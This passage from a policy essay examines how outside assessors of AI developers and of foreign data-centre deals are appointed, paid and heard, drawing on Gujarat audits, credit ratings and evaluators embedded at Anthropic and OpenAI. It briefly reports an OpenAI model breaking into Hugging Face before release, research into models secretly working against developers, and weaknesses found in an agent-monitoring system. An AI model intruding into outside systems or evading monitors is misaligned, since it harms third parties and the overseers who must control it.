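Britain also had more power over Huawei than the US government may have over its own AI developers. British officials distrusted Huawei from the start, and carriers could buy from the Swedish firm Ericsson instead. But US officials have promoted Stargate UAE and want to use the developers' models themselves.

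Mistakes about AI models may also be harder to repair. British carriers can replace Huawei's 5G equipment over seven years, but a developer cannot get stolen model weights back. The oversight board lowered its assurance nearly eight years after Huawei's centre opened, and in that time a thief could have copied several generations of AI models.

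## Outside assessors and who appoints, pays and publishes them

Defence, drug and telecoms companies judge some of the risks of their own business, as AI developers do. Outsiders can see and overrule many more of these judgments in some industries than in others.

| | Who assesses the risk? | Who pays for the assessment? | Who sees the raw evidence? | Who can refuse? | What does an error cost the company? |
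|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence exports | The exporter, unless it asks for a ruling or a licence | The exporter | The exporter, and officials after a disclosure or settlement | The State Department or BIS, if the company applies | A fine, an outside compliance official and possibly an export ban |
| Drugs | The company, and then the FDA for uses that need approval | The company, partly through fees to the FDA | The company and the FDA, but seldom outside researchers | The FDA, or each doctor for an unapproved use | Rejection, withdrawal or lawsuits |
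| Telecoms | In Britain, Huawei's inspection centre and officials; in the US, the carrier | Huawei; the carrier | The centre and officials; the carrier and the firms it hires | British ministers; US regulators where there are foreign owners | Repairs, lost sales, or a fine for breaking an agreement |
| AI deals | The developer, except where its chips need a licence | The developer | The developer and its partners, and officials if a licence allows it | BIS for chips, but nobody for the deal as a whole | Often nothing, unless it breaks export law or misleads investors |

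The company pays for most of the assessment in all four rows. But payment can't be the only thing that affects how tough assessors are, because the inspectors on Huawei's payroll were much tougher on it than American officials were on the Chinese state carriers.

### Five parts of independence

An assessor can be independent in some ways and dependent in others, so it helps to ask five separate questions.

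| Part | Question | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the assessor, and who can remove them? | Shareholders removed the directors who were meant to uphold an agreement with CFIUS |
| Payment | Whose money does the assessor live on? | Auditors in an experiment approved more accounts when they imagined that the company had hired them |
| Access | How much of the evidence can the assessor see? | US officials visited two Chinese carriers only twice each in more than ten years |
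| Publication | Who decides what outsiders can read? | The FDA knew that Study 329 had failed, while doctors read that Paxil worked |
| Consequence | What happens after a bad finding? | Huawei rejected its inspectors' criticism in 2016, and British carriers kept using its equipment |

Even if a company cannot choose its assessor, it may still withhold evidence from the assessor, and a frank report achieves little if no one who reads it can stop the deal.

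### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make assessors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and sends the readings to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditing teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate readings.

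But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. That was usually less than the cost of doing one, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for half of 473 plants, which they picked at random, and left the other half alone. The new arrangement had four elements:

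1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the repeat checks showed them to be.

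Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported emissions as within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. More honest reports would have reduced Gujarat's pollution by less if the regulator had been unable to fine or close plants.

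If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who fakes one will probably get away with it, but the agency has a 96% chance of repeating at least one of 15 faked readings. An assessor of AI deals might handle only two or three a year, so a second team would have to check nearly all of them, or many separate facts within each one.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Many of the Gujarat auditors were also knowingly cheating, whereas an assessor who has come to share an AI developer's view believes what they write. Random assignment might still help, because the developer would no longer be a client the assessor hopes to keep.

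The method works best for facts that someone else can measure again. A second inspector can recount the chips in a building or compare a sample of customer records with the partner's list. But a second opinion on how much influence a Gulf fund has over a developer can't show that the first was wrong.

### Credit ratings and an idea that Congress dropped

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and can switch to a more generous agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed.

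Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the payments are part of the problem. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities made from bundles of debts. Staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that issuers pay with one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

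In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that resembled the Gujarat reform. Under the amendment, a board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission would have chosen which rating agency gave each new structured security, such as a bundle of mortgages, its first rating. Opponents said that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake the board's choice for a government endorsement. In the final law, Congress instead asked the commission to study the idea, and the commission never set up the system.

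The Gujarat scheme addressed the worry about guaranteed work by using repeat checks and tying pay to accuracy. Credit ratings are harder to check quickly because a bond may take years to default. Many judgements about AI deals are also hard to check quickly.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

AI developers have recently started letting outside assessors work inside their offices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods were safe. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the evaluators would see as much as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial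 control. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the offer.

By mid-October Anthropic had let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

METR is fairly independent financially. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts free use of the developers' models. It can afford to turn down a client because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates* from August.

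Its first major assessment after the promise estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

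The evaluators also caught a misleading assurance. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in a private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Anthropic's public wording may therefore have been true, but most readers would have imagined a lower figure.

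In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold, which outsiders could not have known from the public report.

Readers still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may redact. METR was free to publish its main conclusions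 about risk and to describe what was missing.

Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the arrangement over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says independent evaluators should not depend on it financially. It admits that money from a shared pool or a government would be better than its own, but neither source exists yet.

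A billion dollars over five years is small for Accenture, which takes in around $70 billion a year, but the employees who run the Anthropic account may care a great deal about keeping it. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the most important client of its Houston office, and Andersen approved Enron's misleading financial statements.

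### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the work of the other three. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it runs, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems like deception.

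The terms fall short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected documents. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's time. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

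Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. A safety researcher complained in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

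Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This could prevent Apollo from repeating gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most revealing evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Gujarat after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
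| Appointment | Anthropic invited it | OpenAI chose it and approves its staff | A random draw |
| Payment | Donors, plus free use of models | No fee from OpenAI, which covers computing | A central pool |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Plant visits, with surprise repeat checks |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact | Transluce publishes, and OpenAI can request redactions | The regulator gets the report |
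| Consequence | Anthropic decides what to do | OpenAI decides, and a committee of its foundation's board gets the full findings | The regulator can fine or close the plant |

Both arrangements handle payment well, but handle the appointment of assessors and the consequences of their findings badly. An assessor who finds something alarming can tell the public that a problem exists, which may hurt the company, but cannot delay a model or cancel a contract.

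Neither company has publicly asked these assessors to judge its deals. OpenAI limited the first phase to models, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic's promise is slightly broader because it covers the company's "commitments". If Anthropic publicly committed to a security standard for a foreign data centre, its evaluators could reasonably ask to check whether it had met that standard. Anthropic has set no standard for investor leverage, so the evaluators would have nothing to check there.

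### Bank supervisors or Arthur Andersen?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) rejects that comparison. He argues that banks let supervisors in because the law makes them, and that officials can impose heavy fines. He thinks that without that power, evaluators will end up like Arthur Andersen at Enron.

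Karpf also expects pay to undermine them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and thinks evaluators with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the money, will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people invested in the company.

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Ties that close might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

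METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the project. It gave them a "silent exit option", presumably so they could withdraw without publicity, and it contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. Each decision might be reasonable, but together they favour the companies.

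Still, judging by the evidence so far, the Andersen comparison is too harsh. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access. METR's staff also do not look "utterly outmatched", which was Karpf's fear. In three weeks, one of them and a researcher from another group found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents.

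Inside access also has advantages over testing a finished product. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face well before any release, so a test of the final version could not have prevented it, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants this kind of work, but the timing of the breach is a matter of record. Foreign deals pose a similar problem, since an assessor brought in after the chips are delivered has missed the best chance to change the terms.

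Karpf and Amodei disagree less than their exchange suggests about whether governments should make outside evaluation compulsory. Amodei wants governments to require other developers to accept evaluators, and in November included audits and embedded evaluators among five principles for a new law. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could fund evaluators and protect their independence. Karpf's deeper objection is to letting a company design its own supervision. The proposal will be a good test of that objection, because Anthropic would give up valuable control if it recommended that someone else choose its evaluators.

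### Conflicts that the checklist misses

METR and Transluce describe their working conditions using AEF-1, a standard written by a group of AI evaluators. Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in it. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers, so METR could answer "No" for the evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks its contributors about interests from the previous four years.

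The AEF-1 standard forbids the assessed company from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists go further when they write treatment guidelines, by letting a panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote.

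Goodfire has competing interests. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so he thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

Better disclosure would fix the gaps in the checklist, but it would not remove an assessor's fear of losing access, which METR still had after disclosing it. Appointing evaluators for a fixed term would help more, because the developer could not dismiss them after a critical report.

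### Government institutes and state laws

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, so neither needs a developer's money. But both depend largely on developers agreeing to show them unreleased models. The British institute reported its own findings about OpenAI's Astra, while Anthropic made public CAISI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards.

Governments also pay some private assessors. METR receives money from the British institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. This is the closest arrangement in AI to Gujarat's central pool, although developers still decide whether to give METR access.

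Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, mainly about models.

| Law | Main duties | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Developers must say how far they used them, but need not hire any |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The main duties fall on the developer itself |
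| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties to California's | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

California's law also makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights, which could matter for a data centre abroad. But laws about model safety give a state little reason to ask who owns a developer's shares or who else rents chips from its partner. New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million, a trivial sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single round.

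Illinois has gone furthest, because developers there will no longer be able to decide that they don't need an audit. How useful the audits are will depend on who picks the auditors. If developers choose and pay them, as companies do for financial audits, Illinois could end up with a system like Gujarat's old one, which also had strict written rules.

### Too few experts

Only a few groups can assess a frontier model, and companies often use the same ones. METR, for example, works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators also face criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry about an AI catastrophe, so evaluators with ties to it might be too quick to find danger, the opposite of the error that Karpf fears.

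Even with only two qualified assessors, random assignment would stop a developer from rewarding the more lenient one with its next contract. The developer could still offer that assessor a job, so assessors would need to be barred from accepting one for a period after each assessment.

Assessing deals also requires different experts from assessing models. Export investigators can count chips, accountants can trace the owners of a shell company, and military engineers can judge air defences. There are far more of these specialists than experts on frontier models, and Anthropic is less likely to hire them away with a huge salary. Some will have worked for defence contractors or Gulf governments, so they would need to disclose their own conflicts of interest.

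### Keeping the secrets

An assessor who knows how a data centre protects its models is a target for spies. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that let them run public models at its expense, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses.

Security precautions reduce this danger. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only researchers who work directly on an unreleased model may know about it, under a code name (METR, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also supply the evaluators with computers and office space, which reduces the amount of secret material that has to leave the companies' premises.

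But a company that owns the computers its assessors use may be able to see what they search for. That matters little when they are testing a model with the company's help. An assessor who suspected the company's partner of diverting chips would need to keep their notes off the company's computers.

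## A procedure for judging one deal

Outside assessors can examine a deal, but someone must also find out what the developer would gain from it, decide whether it goes ahead, and check later whether the judgement was right. A six-step procedure could cover all of this, and a hypothetical deal shows how it might work.

Suppose a frontier developer worth $600 billion plans a one-gigawatt data centre in a friendly foreign state. The state's sovereign fund will own the building and the chips. Together, the chips will have the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100s, roughly what Epoch AI expects of Stargate UAE. The fund is also buying 1% of the developer's shares for $6 billion, without a board seat.

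| Step | Failure it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes its stake in the deal | Readers don't know how much it wants the deal | A weaker bargaining position |
| It publishes named risks with probabilities | Assurances are too vague to be wrong | Embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Risk staff with no bonus from the deal report to directors who can block it | Managers reward or overrule their own reviewers | Arguments inside the company |
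| An assigned assessor reads the contract | The developer picks a lenient reviewer or hides awkward terms | Fees, and more people who know secrets |
| A public body decides and gives reasons | Nobody judges the deal as a whole | Months of delay |
| Officials publish a redacted assessment and review it later | Nobody checks whether promises were kept | Repeated inspections |

### What the developer stands to gain

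The developer first lists its interests: the $6 billion from the fund, any other business with the state, any executives whose bonuses depend on the deal, and how much more the same computing power would cost elsewhere. The last figure is the most useful. If a site in Texas would cost only slightly more, the developer has little reason to play down the risks abroad, but readers should be much warier if it would cost $3 billion a year more.

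The state would also learn from that figure how hard it could bargain. The developer could give officials the exact number and publish a range, such as $1 billion to $5 billion a year.

Disclosure alone is weak protection, and in experiments it sometimes made advisers exaggerate more. Here it mainly helps the assessor and officials decide what to examine. A developer could evade it by having the fund buy its shares a few months after approval, or by using a different fund. The statement should therefore cover every fund the state controls, and the developer should keep it up to date for two years after the decision.

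### Forecasts that someone can score

OpenAI's phrase "responsibly and securely" could hardly turn out to be wrong, because the company never said what would count as failure. In the invented deal, the developer has to give probabilities for specific events. The assessor defines these events and gives its own probabilities for them. If the developer defined them, it could choose events that nobody would ever observe.

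| Event within five years | Developer | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find more than 1% of the chips missing or rented to a barred customer | 4% | 8% |
| Investigators confirm that someone copied a model's weights from the site | 2% | 4% |
| An attack takes more than half the site offline for a week | 6% | 20% |
| The developer weakens a safeguard at the state's request | 5% | 10% |
| The site refuses an inspection or delays it by more than two days | 15% | 40% |

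The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an attack closes the site and the state delays an inspection, but nothing else on the list happens. The developer's average score is then 0.32 and the assessor's is 0.20. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the developer's score.

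One bad score proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen. A developer needs dozens of forecasts before its record shows whether its estimates are accurate. If it gives each of 50 independent risks a 2% chance and is right, the probability that four or more happen is less than 2%. If the true chance of each is 10%, that probability is about 75%.

The score also gives developers only a weak incentive to be honest. If a developer privately believes a risk is 10% but publishes 2%, its expected score worsens only from 0.090 to 0.096, and no company would give up a huge data centre to avoid such a small penalty. The forecasts are still useful because they build the kind of track record that Goldman thought laypeople could use.

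The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments suggest that such records do measure skill, since the best forecasters in one year tended to stay near the top in the next. But those tournaments had hundreds of questions, and most were resolved within months. A theft that nobody detects would never count against the developer, so the list includes events that outsiders can see, such as refused inspections.

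### Firewalls in banks and audit firms

Banks have tried for more than 20 years to keep the pursuit of business from biasing their analysts. In the late 1990s, analysts at investment banks praised the shares of companies whose business their employers wanted. In 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate their research departments from investment banking. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or bring analysts to sales pitches.

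The firewall partly worked. Ohad Kadan and colleagues reported in 2009 that analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares. But they were still reluctant to publish negative advice, which is the kind a risk reviewer most needs to give. Banks also found ways around the rules. When Toys "R" Us was choosing banks for a planned share sale in 2010, it first asked their analysts for their views. An industry regulator later fined ten banks a total of $43.5 million for promising favourable research to win the work.

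There is good evidence against paying deal bonuses to reviewers. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied a bank that began paying some of its loan officers by the volume they lent. Those officers approved more and larger loans, and more of the loans defaulted. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk departments before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, though this may be because cautious banks are more likely to have such departments.

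Audit firms are a less encouraging example. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years. In Britain, the regulator asked the four largest firms to run their audit businesses separately by 2024, so that consulting profits would not subsidise auditors' pay. It is too early to know whether this improved British audits, and in both countries the company still pays its auditor.

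In the invented deal, a committee of directors sets the risk staff's pay, and nobody on the team gets a bonus if the deal closes. Shares are a bigger problem than bonuses at AI companies, because a reviewer may own millions of dollars' worth. The developer could pay a dozen reviewers in cash or a broad stock market fund instead of company shares, at very little cost. This would remove only some of the bias. Agents on flat fees in the valuation experiment still took their clients' side, and executives could still tell reviewers that helpful ones get promoted.

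### Directors who can say no

Objections from the risk staff are useful only if someone can act on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual governing bodies that could, in principle, block a dangerous deal.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can block any company action "relating to safety and security", which might well cover a foreign data centre. But all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Employees can also force a board to back down from a decision it has the legal power to make. When an earlier OpenAI board fired Altman in November 2023, 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors gave in.

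The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as "financially disinterested". Some also know a lot about national security. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group that advises the US government on defence.

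The trustees are closer to the company than that description implies. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the job affected his judgment as a trustee. But a trustee who can move straight into the company's management may hesitate to upset it, and a waiting period of two or three years before taking such a job would remove that incentive.

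Outsiders also can't tell what the trust could do about a data centre. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. It is unclear whether running that model in a building owned by a foreign fund counts as a transfer. For model releases, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided first and then informed the board and the trust.

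The founders are more powerful than the trust in some respects. They jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That is roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, a deal that raised the share price by 1% would have made each founder about $210 million richer, though all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

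Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither had a founder's financial stake in the share price, so risk staff could reasonably report to this committee. The law professors Fan and Nguyen want to require AI start-ups to have similar committees.

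Fried and Reiter warn that such guardians can do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence, because they considered sales in the occupied territories inconsistent with that mission. Unilever lost billions in market value and then gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the brand there permanently. Fried and Reiter report that the brand's next owner changed the bylaws, adding a term limit that disqualified three of the directors, and that the other independent directors resigned.

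They prefer Anthropic's design because a large majority of shareholders could dismiss the guardians, which gives the guardians a reason to be moderate. Fried concedes in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that nobody has tested it yet. The argument makes sense for protecting investors, but much less for protecting national security, because the people who could dismiss the guardians profit from the deal.

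A narrower power might avoid both problems. In the invented deal, three directors can block the data centre, but only on security grounds and with written reasons. The developer can't remove them during the review without telling the public body that will decide. That requirement would have exposed the shareholders in the CFIUS case who quietly removed the directors meant to watch them.

### Reading the contract and deciding

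As in the Gujarat experiment, a random draw picks the assessor, here from a pool of teams with security clearance. The team reads the whole contract, including the share purchase. Suppose it finds a clause, not disclosed in the announcement, that lets the fund cancel half its investment if the developer moves more than a fifth of its computing out of the country. The fund has no board seat, but it could threaten to withdraw $3 billion to influence where the developer keeps its models.

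Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, are any good, list safeguards that such a team could look for:

- The partner has no Chinese owners and uses no equipment from blacklisted companies such as Huawei.
- Chinese customers can't rent the chips to train advanced models or for military work.
- The partner needs American permission before it passes chips to anyone else.
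- It regularly reports where the chips are and how it protects them.

They also prefer American ownership of the chips, or several competing local owners, to one state-backed company. The hypothetical deal meets neither condition, so its other safeguards need to be stronger.

An assessment costing $10 million would add less than 0.03% to the cost of a cluster like Stargate UAE. The contract might still leave out promises executives made in conversation, so both sides should sign a statement to the government that no other promises exist, since knowingly lying in that statement would be a crime.

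A public body then decides on the whole deal. BIS could lead, because the chips need its licence, while the Treasury examines the share purchase and the Defense Department examines the danger of attack. In this example, they approve the deal on three conditions: the parties must delete the cancellation clause, ship only a quarter of the chips at first, and hold the rest until the site has working air defences and has passed an inspection.

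The officials must answer each of the assessor's main findings in writing, because the public would learn nothing from a one-line appeal to national security. Lutnick's order against Anthropic's models, which came without details, shows why this is needed. Congress would probably have to change the 2018 export law first. That law keeps licence applications confidential unless the government finds that releasing them serves the national interest, and it shields most licensing decisions from ordinary court review.

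### Looking again

Officials, not the developer, decide what to remove from the assessment before publishing it. The British reports on Huawei's equipment show that inspectors can describe serious weaknesses without helping an attacker. Officials review the deal after a year and before each new delivery of chips, and publish the forecasts' scores as the outcomes become known. Regular reviews would avoid the neglect that weakened the Chinese carriers' security agreements.

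A review matters only if officials can still change the deal. By the second year, the developer and the state will have spent billions and will argue that it is too late to stop. Delivering the chips in batches lets officials withhold later batches. Officials will also have leverage after that, because Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that AI chips need replacing every three to five years, so the state will keep needing new licences.

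### Suing over a misleading assurance

Developers would be more careful with their assurances if false ones cost them money. American law has two main ways to impose that cost, and neither fits national security well.

Outside a registration document like Anthropic's S-1, investors who sue over a false statement generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a company may be liable even for a sincere opinion in a registration document if it leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer could be liable if it wrote "we believe the site is secure" in its S-1 without mentioning that its own reviewers had objected.

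Vague assurances are legally much safer for a company than specific ones. After Russian spies hacked the software company SolarWinds, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued it over what it had said about its security. In 2024 a judge threw out most of the case, including claims about general boasts in press releases and blog posts, but let the commission pursue its claim about a detailed statement on passwords and access controls. The commission dropped the rest of the case in 2025. A lawyer who read that ruling would advise a developer to say "responsibly and securely" and never to publish a probability. The procedure therefore needs a law that requires the forecasts and protects developers whose honest forecasts turn out to be wrong.

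Investors can also recover only their own losses. If chips from the site reached the Chinese army but the share price didn't fall, investors would have nothing to sue for.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against deceptive statements without proving that the company meant to deceive. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies have also received such demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs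 testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

These documents should let the agency compare what the companies told customers with what their own staff knew, a comparison outsiders can't make for a foreign data centre. If it finds a large gap and acts on it, developers will have a reason to be more careful about all their assurances. But the inquiry concerns harm to consumers. A citizen worried about diverted chips isn't a customer, though a business that bought a model because the developer said its servers were secure might count as a deceived one. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It gets an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

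The agency's independence is also questionable. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the President's Super Intelligence Force, which sets rules for AI companies after security incidents. The agency has named only Anthropic as a target of the demands for testimony. That could be because of what Anthropic did or its quarrels with the administration.

### The case against the procedure

The most obvious drawback is delay. If the developer has four weeks for its statements, the assessor 90 days and the officials 45, the review takes more than five months. Stargate UAE is likely to take over two and a half years from announcement to full size, so builders could prepare a site like it during the review. That saves time but makes refusal harder, because the state will already have spent money. Holding back the chips until the decision limits this problem, since they are usually the most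 expensive part.

Competitors might skip the procedure. If it were voluntary, a careful developer could lose the site to a less careful one, and Amodei's memo shows how strongly that fear affects even a company with misgivings. If the procedure were a condition of the chip licence, it would bind everyone who needs American chips, including a cloud company that builds the site and rents it to a developer. It would not bind a Chinese company that uses Chinese chips. CSET warned in 2025 that the time for securing good terms in the Gulf might be shrinking as China's chips and cloud companies improved. A state that disliked the conditions could threaten to buy from Huawei instead, and officials would have to judge whether the threat was serious.

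More people would know the site's secrets, and one of them might leak the plans or be an easy target for spies. The assessor could read the most sensitive documents in a government building and take no copies away, though this would slow the work.

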